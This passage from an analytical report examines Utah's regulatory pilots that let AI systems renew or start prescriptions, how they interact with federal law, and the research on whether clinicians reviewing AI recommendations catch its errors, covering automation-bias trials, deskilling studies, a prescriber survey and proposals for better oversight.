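Federal law is an obstacle to any of these schemes because it requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe prescription drugs. H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if the state authorised it to prescribe and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It had not become law by July 2026, when the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws still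 technically did not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. It would not require supervised stages, so the states and the FDA would have to add them.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah has already begun testing staged release on patients, without creating a licence for AI. It does this through "regulatory mitigation", which relaxes or waives a state rule for one company for a limited time. The state's AI office needs the signature of the head of the agency that enforces the rule. For the prescribing pilots, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

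The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Despite its title, all three parties signed it in October 2025. The Division promised not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice, or certain telehealth rules, when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription as the agreement allows. Patients kept their right to sue.

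The Division also promised not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals and relying on the AI, provided that the clinician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of AI Policy's assurance that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". The standards still exist, but the Division has agreed not to enforce some of them here. A doctor who supervises a resident badly has no such promise, which weakens the comparison with medical training.

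Doctronic's agreement lasts 12 months from signing, but the public launch came only in January 2026, so part of the term had passed before Doctronic had many patients. The state avoided this problem in its later agreement with Nolla, which starts the 12 months when the product becomes available to customers, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

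### What Doctronic can renew, and how

Published counts of the eligible drugs range from 190 to "nearly 200". The list attached to the agreement has 192 entries, but the state later removed flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in one of the listed headache medicines. That leaves 190 if the state made no other changes. The list includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives, blood thinners and vitamin E.

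The agreement excludes controlled substances, and the company also left out injectable drugs. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* that pain management drugs were excluded too, but the list contains ibuprofen, naproxen and several other painkillers.

A renewal works roughly like this:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
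2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. If it cannot, it turns the patient away and gives them an email address for technical support.
3. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a physician.
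4. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that the patient should have had.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician.
6. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

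The software cannot start a drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and after a limited number of renewals they need an appointment with a clinician.

These questions would probably identify a patient like the woman who had stopped her blood pressure tablets because they made her dizzy, provided she answered honestly. The software could not choose another drug for her, so it would have to refer her. The state wants companies to treat such referrals as a sign that the system is working, and says its agreements give them no incentive to refer fewer patients. That may be too optimistic, because Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and each referral takes up the time of a physician the company has to pay.

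Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Its AI and the human clinician had the same top diagnosis in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. This was limited evidence for a renewal service because the patients had come with new problems and Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study.

### The three phases

Under the signed agreement, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review all of its decisions afterwards. After that, physicians review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses the referred cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

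Becker's reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the same rule. The agreement as signed did not require this, but the state has since amended it so that each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group.

Before the amendment, reviews of 250 patients with high blood pressure could have been enough to let the system renew antidepressants and blood thinners without a physician's prior approval. The drug list divides its entries into nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If those classes are the groups in the amended rule, each would need at least 250 reviewed prescriptions, or 2,250 in total, before the whole list could move to the next phase. A small group such as eye drops might not reach 250 during the pilot.

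The sources also disagree about when sampling begins. Dinsmore says a random sample of about 10% follows directly after the first 250 renewals, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* places a 10% sample in the second phase. But the agreement requires physicians to review all decisions for 1,000 patients before any sampling begins, and the state's summary of changes to the contract does not mention a change to this requirement.

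More seriously, the agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum result. The state has to approve the move to the second phase, so it can still refuse if the results are poor, but neither the company nor the public knows in advance what result would be good enough. The agreement also has no rule for returning the system to an earlier phase if its performance declines, although the state can demand changes or end the pilot.

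The agreement also does not limit Doctronic to one version of the software. Doctronic plans to update the AI regularly and use clinical outcomes in its training. This could improve the system, but the version that works independently may not be the one physicians checked.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the remaining 9%. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended it.

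If the same percentages held for 1,000 requests, the numbers would be:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second thought renewal was appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician thought renewal was appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| AI referred the case and the physician thought this was right | 193 |
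| AI referred the case and the physician thought this was overcautious | 87 |

The 91% figure is more useful than the 97% figure. The second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had accepted, they would probably have questioned some of those. But a physician can want another blood test without having found a dangerous error, so the 91% figure doesn't mean that 9% of the renewals would have harmed someone.

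Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither its article nor TechTarget's gives the number of cases, so the percentages are hard to interpret. If there were 100 requests, and so 72 recommended renewals, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 82% to 96%. With 1,000 requests, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may have been honest but work for a company that needs good results to expand. They also used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI had failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician might not have known about it either, and would then have agreed with the AI. The state has started an independent review, which will be more informative if the reviewers can contact some patients or see their medical records.

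The results are better evidence that the system was cautious. Physicians thought 31% of its referrals were unnecessary, and Dr Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If Doctronic adjusts the system, it will start approving cases it used to refer. These are likely to be harder than the ones in the May results, so physicians should again review them in advance.

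An earlier state update, about three months after launch, reported no serious safety incidents. When the AI and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page also noted that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. The state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

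### Whether the system needs the patient's full record

Surescripts can show what a pharmacy dispensed, but not the patient's latest kidney test or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. Critics of the pilot wanted Doctronic to have access to patients' electronic health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026).

It compared three options. Under the first, Doctronic would have to obtain the record or hold a free video appointment with the patient before renewing anything. Under the second, Doctronic would recommend both to the patient but could still renew if the patient declined, as long as it recorded the reason. Under the third, the pilot would continue unchanged. The state recommended the second.

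Its main argument was that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions with incomplete information. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without checking recent tests closely, and telehealth doctors often lack records from a patient's other providers. Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill of some drugs without contacting the prescriber. A strict requirement would also exclude some of the people the pilot might help most. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

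This is a fair comparison, and the state acknowledged its limits. It said that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine them, and that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic mostly handles.

Two of the state's other arguments are weaker. It reasoned that a compulsory record would add little safety, partly because a physician was already reviewing every renewal, but physicians stop reviewing every renewal when the second phase begins. The state also claimed that the drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, and doctors normally check blood tests for patients on either one.

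The memorandum proposes blood tests for other drugs on the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. They would get a 30-day supply at first, see a physician after about 90 days and need current laboratory results on file. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Those on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.

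These precautions are sensible, but they undermine the claim that the system rarely needs the record. A better compromise might be to require recent results for the drugs that depend on them and let patients decline access for the rest.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

The state has signed more agreements while the Doctronic pilot continues. Legion Health's pilot covers maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, but excludes antipsychotics, benzodiazepines and all controlled substances. The system must immediately refer patients who show signs of suicidal thoughts or mania, have severe side effects, are pregnant or ask to speak to a person.

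Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Legion's has pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's AI to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Neither Doctronic's 91% nor its more generous 97% would have met this standard. The two companies may count agreement differently, and a request for more information might not count against Legion. Even so, it is hard to see why Doctronic's system, which covers a much wider range of drugs, should have no published minimum.

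Another company, August AI, received permission in October 2026 to renew maintenance drugs for stable adults. Its app checks Surescripts and screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). At first, licensed prescribers will review the refills before they are issued. In another October pilot, Expect Fitness will use AI to assign diagnoses and plan exercises for women with pelvic floor problems. Physical therapists will initially check the plans.

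Nolla's acne service is a larger step than prescription renewal, because the AI makes the diagnosis and starts the treatment. In a renewal, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient, who has usually taken the drug without serious trouble. Nolla's system has to distinguish acne from similar conditions such as rosacea.

Patients must be at least 18. They answer questions for 10 to 15 minutes and upload photographs of their face. The system scores the acne and can prescribe only creams and other topical drugs from a list that physicians have approved. It cannot prescribe pills or isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Patients check in every week, and those who do not improve move to a human clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

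Nolla says its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in its own tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. The company's chief medical advisor told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases. Physicians will review the first 100 patients in advance and the next group afterwards, then check a monthly sample. NDTV Profit puts the second group at 400 patients and KSL at about 500, perhaps because 500 is the total for both groups.

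Nolla therefore needs fewer cases reviewed in advance than Legion does, even though its AI makes new diagnoses. The best justification for this difference is the lower risk of harm. An unsuitable cream may irritate the skin, but the patient can stop using it, whereas someone who runs out of an antidepressant or takes the wrong one can become very ill. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, gave a similar reason for choosing acne, calling it common and comparatively low-risk.

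Nolla already hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and is considering contraceptives. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned about this kind of gradual expansion. Good results with acne creams would be weak evidence that the system can safely handle contraceptives, some of which raise the risk of blood clots, so each new use should begin with full review.

The state has also changed how it prepares these pilots. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend it. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals, and board members helped develop Nolla's pilot. Independent clinicians review applications, and outside evaluators will assess new ones. Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health have signed agreements to test AI tools and report their findings. Hospitals could be useful testing sites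 because they can follow patients and may have less reason than a start-up to present a product favourably.

Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare, which is some evidence against the fear that the state would rush it through. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026 and did not renew automatically. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the state's current rules allow two. Any extension would be a good time to add a pass mark and a rule for returning to an earlier phase.

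### State medical practice or federal device

Utah can set aside only its own laws, so its agreements leave federal law in force and make the companies responsible for any federal permission they need. It is unclear whether an AI prescriber falls under state rules for practising medicine, federal rules for devices or both.

State politicians have favoured the first answer. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the senator who sponsored the underlying law said that the Doctronic pilot reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device". Boyd was less certain, telling Politico that there were now "devices — maybe you could call them devices" that claimed to practise medicine, and that Utah would handle its own side and leave the FDA to work out the rest.

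The FDA declined to comment on the pilot in January, saying the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's. By July, it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, the Associated Press reported. However, the agency's guidance on decision-support software exempts only software that advises health professionals, so the exemption would not seem to cover Doctronic's system, which deals directly with patients. In August, the FDA also used an AI system that prescribes antibiotics by itself as an example in its discussion paper on medical devices. The paper did not settle which systems count as devices, but the example suggests that the FDA does not consider prescribing software purely a matter for the states.

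Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later decide that the companies need its authorisation. The FDA could easily reverse a decision not to intervene, and Utah's agreement would not then protect Doctronic. Patients who had come to rely on the service could lose it suddenly.

An AI renewal may also not be a valid prescription under federal drug law. Utah's solution is to issue each renewal under a physician's name and licence. This is convincing while the physician reviews every renewal, but less so in the second phase, when the physician has approved a general protocol and may not see the patient's case until after the pharmacy has received the prescription.

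There are good reasons to let a state go first. A pilot in one state exposes fewer people to a faulty system, and licensing officials know more than device reviewers about supervising clinicians. Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes for relaxing rules, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. However, the same software would run in every state, so 50 separate reviews would repeat much of the work, and a company could start wherever the requirements were weakest. Doctronic's founders have considered seeking a national route.

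Combining FDA review with state oversight, as H.R. 238 would, seems better than relying on either alone. The FDA could test the software before any patient used it, and the state could then decide how closely physicians should supervise it. Companies would have to wait longer, and the FDA would first have to decide how to test such systems. But at present, a patient in Utah may receive a prescription from software that the FDA has never reviewed, and once the second phase begins, the prescription may also be issued without a physician checking it first.

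## Do clinicians catch the system's errors?

Clinician approval and staged release both depend on clinicians noticing when the software is wrong. A tribunal's order does too if it names a doctor who can overrule the system, and so does a regulator's authorisation for supervised use.

### What a reviewer has to do

A reviewer has to detect a wrong recommendation, replace it with a better one and leave right recommendations alone. The rate at which reviewers agree with the software does not measure any of this. Suppose the software makes 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and three doctors each review all of them:

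| Reviewer | Agreement with the software | Wrong recommendations stopped | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 1,900 |
| Rejects 100 at random | 95% | About 5 of 100 | About 95 of 1,900 |
| Reads each one carefully | 95% | 80 of 100 | 20 of 1,900 |

The 91% agreement rate in Utah's prescribing pilot cannot show whether Doctronic's physicians would stop a dangerous renewal. A careful doctor can have the same agreement rate as one who rejects recommendations at random, and a doctor who approves everything without reading it would have the highest rate.

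Clinicians who reject a wrong recommendation also have to choose a suitable treatment in its place. A doctor who rejects an unsuitable antibiotic but prescribes another unsuitable one has detected the error without correcting it.

Review becomes harder to justify as the software improves. If the software is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrects 13 of those errors but also changes 13 of the 980 correct recommendations for the worse, a rate of only 1.3%, leaves the total at 20 errors. Review could still help if the errors it removed were more dangerous than the ones it added.

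### When the advice is wrong

The most direct test is to give doctors advice that contains deliberate errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues did this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

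Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The difference in choosing the right leading diagnosis was 18.3 points. These averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the difference in the other three was probably larger.

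About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. They had about 12 minutes per case, much longer than a doctor has when approving a queue of prescriptions. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers should stay aware of automation bias, but many of these physicians followed bad advice even though they had studied how to evaluate AI output.

Every physician in the trial had access to the AI, so the trial does not show that they performed worse with it than they would have without it. An AI that makes a serious error in half its cases is also unrealistic. Errors are rarer in ordinary use, so they do less harm overall but may be harder to spot because doctors do not expect them.

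Earlier work found the same tendency in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

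A more recent experiment measured the benefit of good advice separately from the harm of bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

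Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. Physicians were far from accepting CORA's answers blindly, but they let through about a third of the errors they could have stopped.

The result depended heavily on whether the physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer:

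| Situation | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random. Physicians may have been more likely to see support for an answer when they already doubted their own. Even so, the result is a problem for the American rule on decision-support software. The rule relies on showing professionals the basis for a recommendation, but a citation can make bad advice more convincing as well as help doctors accept good advice.

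Some studies report much lower rates of harm, partly because they divide by all cases rather than only those where the AI was wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial of AI-assisted pathology, 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The AI was wrong in 120 observations, so the rate among those was 10%. The 0.2% rate is the right one for estimating how many patients the arrangement would harm, but the 10% rate is a better measure of how well the pathologists were checking.

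*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that patients used before real consultations with a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell from doctors' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot, and they took this as evidence that doctors were not simply copying its assessments. This offers some reassurance, but the evidence is indirect. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly what the doctors would have written anyway, the notes would look alike however closely the doctors had read them.

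### Whether the doctor adds anything to the software

A doctor who misses some of the software's errors could still be worth having if the two together did better than the software alone, but several trials have not found that they do.

The best-known early example is a 2024 trial of 50 American physicians by Goh and colleagues. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

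Two later trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) found more benefit to physicians from using AI, but physicians with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in either trial. In one, also by Goh and colleagues, physicians managed patients' care better with GPT-4 but took longer. In the other, published by Everett and colleagues in 2026, physicians did better with AI whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

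Similarly, the counts in the dermatology study imply that CORA alone was right in about 87% of the 736 decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who had seen its answers. The physicians rejected more good advice than bad, largely because most of the advice was good.

These comparisons favour the software because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and written down the relevant findings, so the doctor cannot add any information that the software lacks. In the metformin example, the doctor improved the decision by telephoning the patient, which a written case would not have allowed. The trials are therefore good evidence that doctors add little when they work from the same text as the software, as a physician reviewing prescriptions from a queue roughly does. They are much weaker evidence about a doctor who sees the patient.

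### Where clinicians did better with AI

AI has clearly helped clinicians in some settings, such as colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial of 795 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1% of patients when software marked suspicious areas on the screen and in 46.6% when it did not. A doctor can recognize a false alarm by looking at the bowel again, but most prescribing decisions are harder to verify.

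A trial in Kenya bears more directly on treatment. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a company in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it.

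AI Consult reverses the usual order of review. The officer enters the findings and plan, and the software checks them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can then change the plan or ignore the signal.

Among 2,000 consultations that reviewers examined, the odds of a diagnosis being rated appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group than in the other group, and the odds of a treatment plan being rated appropriate were 71% higher. Agweyu and colleagues note that an earlier study of about 40,000 visits at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), also found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with a similar tool.

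Patients did not clearly benefit, however. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no difference. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

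A panel of Kenyan family physicians examined 1,000 red signals and judged the AI's advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. It had rated 82 pieces of advice as neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned good advice.

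The main problem in these clinics therefore seems to have been that officers did not act on good advice, rather than that they trusted bad advice. Some may have had reasons that did not appear in the record, such as a patient who could not afford a test. But clinicians who can overrule the software can reject good advice as well as bad, and studies that plant errors can only measure whether they reject the bad advice.

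### Whether clinicians keep the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on AI for years might lose the ability to notice its mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues raised this worry in 2025 with a study of Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI. They looked only at procedures done without AI, so that any change would reflect the doctors' own performance. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures.

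Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reported a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 for the drop of 6 percentage points. The researchers concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, which is suitably cautious because they did not randomise anyone. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully without having lost any skill.

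A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

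For the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. It was 36.3% after the AI was removed, which was about the same as at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The six experienced doctors' share hardly changed, at 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. So using the AI did not lastingly improve the doctors' skills, and it did not seem to harm them.

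The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors in a planned sequence, which makes it somewhat more convincing. But it was small, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so a modest loss of skill remains possible. Spotting a polyp on a screen is quite different from noticing that a dose is too high for someone's kidneys, so drawing conclusions about prescribing from either study would be risky.

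### Price's argument for relying less on reviewers

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks policymakers expect too much of individual clinicians (summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*). He argues that regulators test products and hospitals are supposed to test them again locally, but both rely on clinicians to catch whatever they missed, and most clinicians have neither the time nor the expertise to do this.

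Price gives the example of a program that detected pneumonia on X-rays. It worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray at a time would have had little chance of discovering this, but a statistician comparing results from several hospitals could have found it quickly.

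Bias is also hard to see from one case. Price notes that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. A doctor who did not know which patients the developer had studied could hardly judge whether the system suited their own patient.

In the short term, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give reviewers clear and limited tasks, with training and continued monitoring. In the long term, he wants responsibility to move away from the individual clinician. Developers would have to test how their systems perform with minimal clinical oversight, regulators would evaluate them on that basis, and experts would audit random samples once the systems were in use. He also thinks this would help places with few doctors, where a system that is safe only under expert supervision is of little use.

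A supporter of clinician approval can accept much of this and still want a doctor to review each decision. Only pooled data could reveal the pneumonia program's fault, but other errors are visible only in the individual case. The doctor in the metformin example could not have learned from an audit of last month's decisions that her patient had been vomiting. An audit also finds errors after they have reached patients, whereas a reviewer who stops even 65% of errors does so beforehand.

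Price himself says that many smaller hospitals lack the staff to test AI locally. If regulators relaxed clinician review before anyone had built a replacement, patients at those hospitals would have neither safeguard.

Price seems right that clinicians are a poor defence against faults in a system's design, and the experiments with planted errors support his view that it is dangerous to rely on clinicians to catch every error. His proposal is less persuasive where the doctor has information that the software lacks. Testing systems without clinicians would be useful whether or not one accepts his proposal, because it would show how many errors remain for a reviewer to catch.

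### What prescribers say they would permit

Clinicians are reluctant to give up the final decision. In *The Clinician's Veto*, a preprint from June 2026, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues surveyed 136 people with authority to prescribe in the United States. Three-quarters were physicians and most of the others were nurse practitioners. Most respondents (86%) already used AI at work.

The survey asked prescribers whether they would support or oppose "AI agents operating as prescribers without requiring clinician sign-off". Support was 5% or less for any new prescription and for refills of high-risk drugs. For refills of low-risk drugs, it was 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for those with them. Renewing low-risk drugs for stable patients is close to what Utah's first pilot does, so most of these prescribers would not support the pilot once physicians stopped approving each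 renewal.

The researchers then described a system that stops and refers a case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set level. They specified that this confidence should be calibrated, so that decisions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. When asked how much this mechanism affected their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% of respondents chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without one.

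The question offered no option for people who would refuse AI prescribing under any conditions, and many of them probably chose the strongest option instead. The low support in the earlier questions suggests quite a few people held this view. It would therefore be a mistake to read the answers as conditional support.

Respondents thought that a badly calibrated system would be less safe than one with no referral mechanism. This makes sense if people become less vigilant when a system falsely appears cautious. Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to be mainly responsible for setting the confidence level, though no alternative won a majority.

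The survey also asked what a clinician should see when the system refers a case. When the reason for referral was that the evidence did not favour one drug, 71% wanted a comparison of the options. When the reason was that the system had data on few similar patients, 47% wanted only the patient's clinical data, with no recommendation. This second preference fits the experiments, since doctors can't defer to a recommendation they haven't been shown.

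The respondents came mostly from one university-linked hospital system, and the researchers acknowledge that people with strong objections may have been more likely to answer. The survey also measures what prescribers want, not whether they would catch errors. LaRocco and colleagues argue that a system with all these safeguards would be closer to supervised decision support than to an autonomous prescriber. That may be true when the system refers many cases, but it would still act alone whenever its confidence was high, and referral would not catch the errors it made in those cases.

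### What makes review better

Time is the most obvious need. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians read transcripts and medical histories, compared several AI-written notes and wrote criteria for scoring them, which took a median of 18 minutes per case. Approving a prescription is a smaller task, and several of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the software. But at 18 minutes a case, a doctor would complete six or seven reviews in two hours, compared with 200 in the earlier example.

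Reviewers also need the original data. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably prevent this. Explanations can even increase trust in a wrong recommendation. For a dose change, showing the last three kidney tests and the exact guideline passage is probably more useful than showing the software's explanation.

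A warning about the particular case can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the design of the Pakistani trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, with its colour based on the average rating of three language models from other families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement is encouraging, but the traffic light will be green if all the models make the same mistake, and doctors may then be even less likely to question the recommendation.

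A hospital can test whether reviewers are paying attention by inserting errors into their normal work. For example, the software might occasionally recommend twice the correct dose, then block the prescription if the doctor approves it. Because the hospital knows how many errors it inserted, it can calculate the share that doctors caught, which it can't do from agreement rates alone.

Measuring how often a doctor catches errors takes a fairly large number of seeded errors. A doctor who catches 13 of 20 has caught 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. With 65 of 100, the range narrows to between 55% and 74%. Showing each doctor 100 false recommendations would take a lot of time, so a hospital may have to judge a group of reviewers together.

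The test cases must also look real. Clinicians in the study by Shah and colleagues correctly recognised 86% of artificial cases, partly because the conversations were too tidy. They also mistook 37% of real cases for artificial ones, so some of their correct answers came from a readiness to suspect any case. Still, a doctor who can recognise test cases will pay attention to them and perhaps to little else. Changing one detail in a real past case should work better than inventing a patient.

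A blinded second reading reveals errors that were not planted as a test. Another clinician decides what to do for a random sample of patients without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include cases that the first reviewer accepted, but Doctronic's second reviews left these out. If two reviewers each caught 65% of errors independently, together they would catch 88%. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because a case that misleads one doctor is likely to mislead another.

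Hospitals should audit overrides to check whether the doctor or the system was right, and whether the doctor's alternative was any better. The Kenyan results suggest that these audits might find many cases where doctors rejected good advice. Auditing overrides cannot find the wrong recommendations that doctors accepted, so hospitals also need seeded errors or second readings.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

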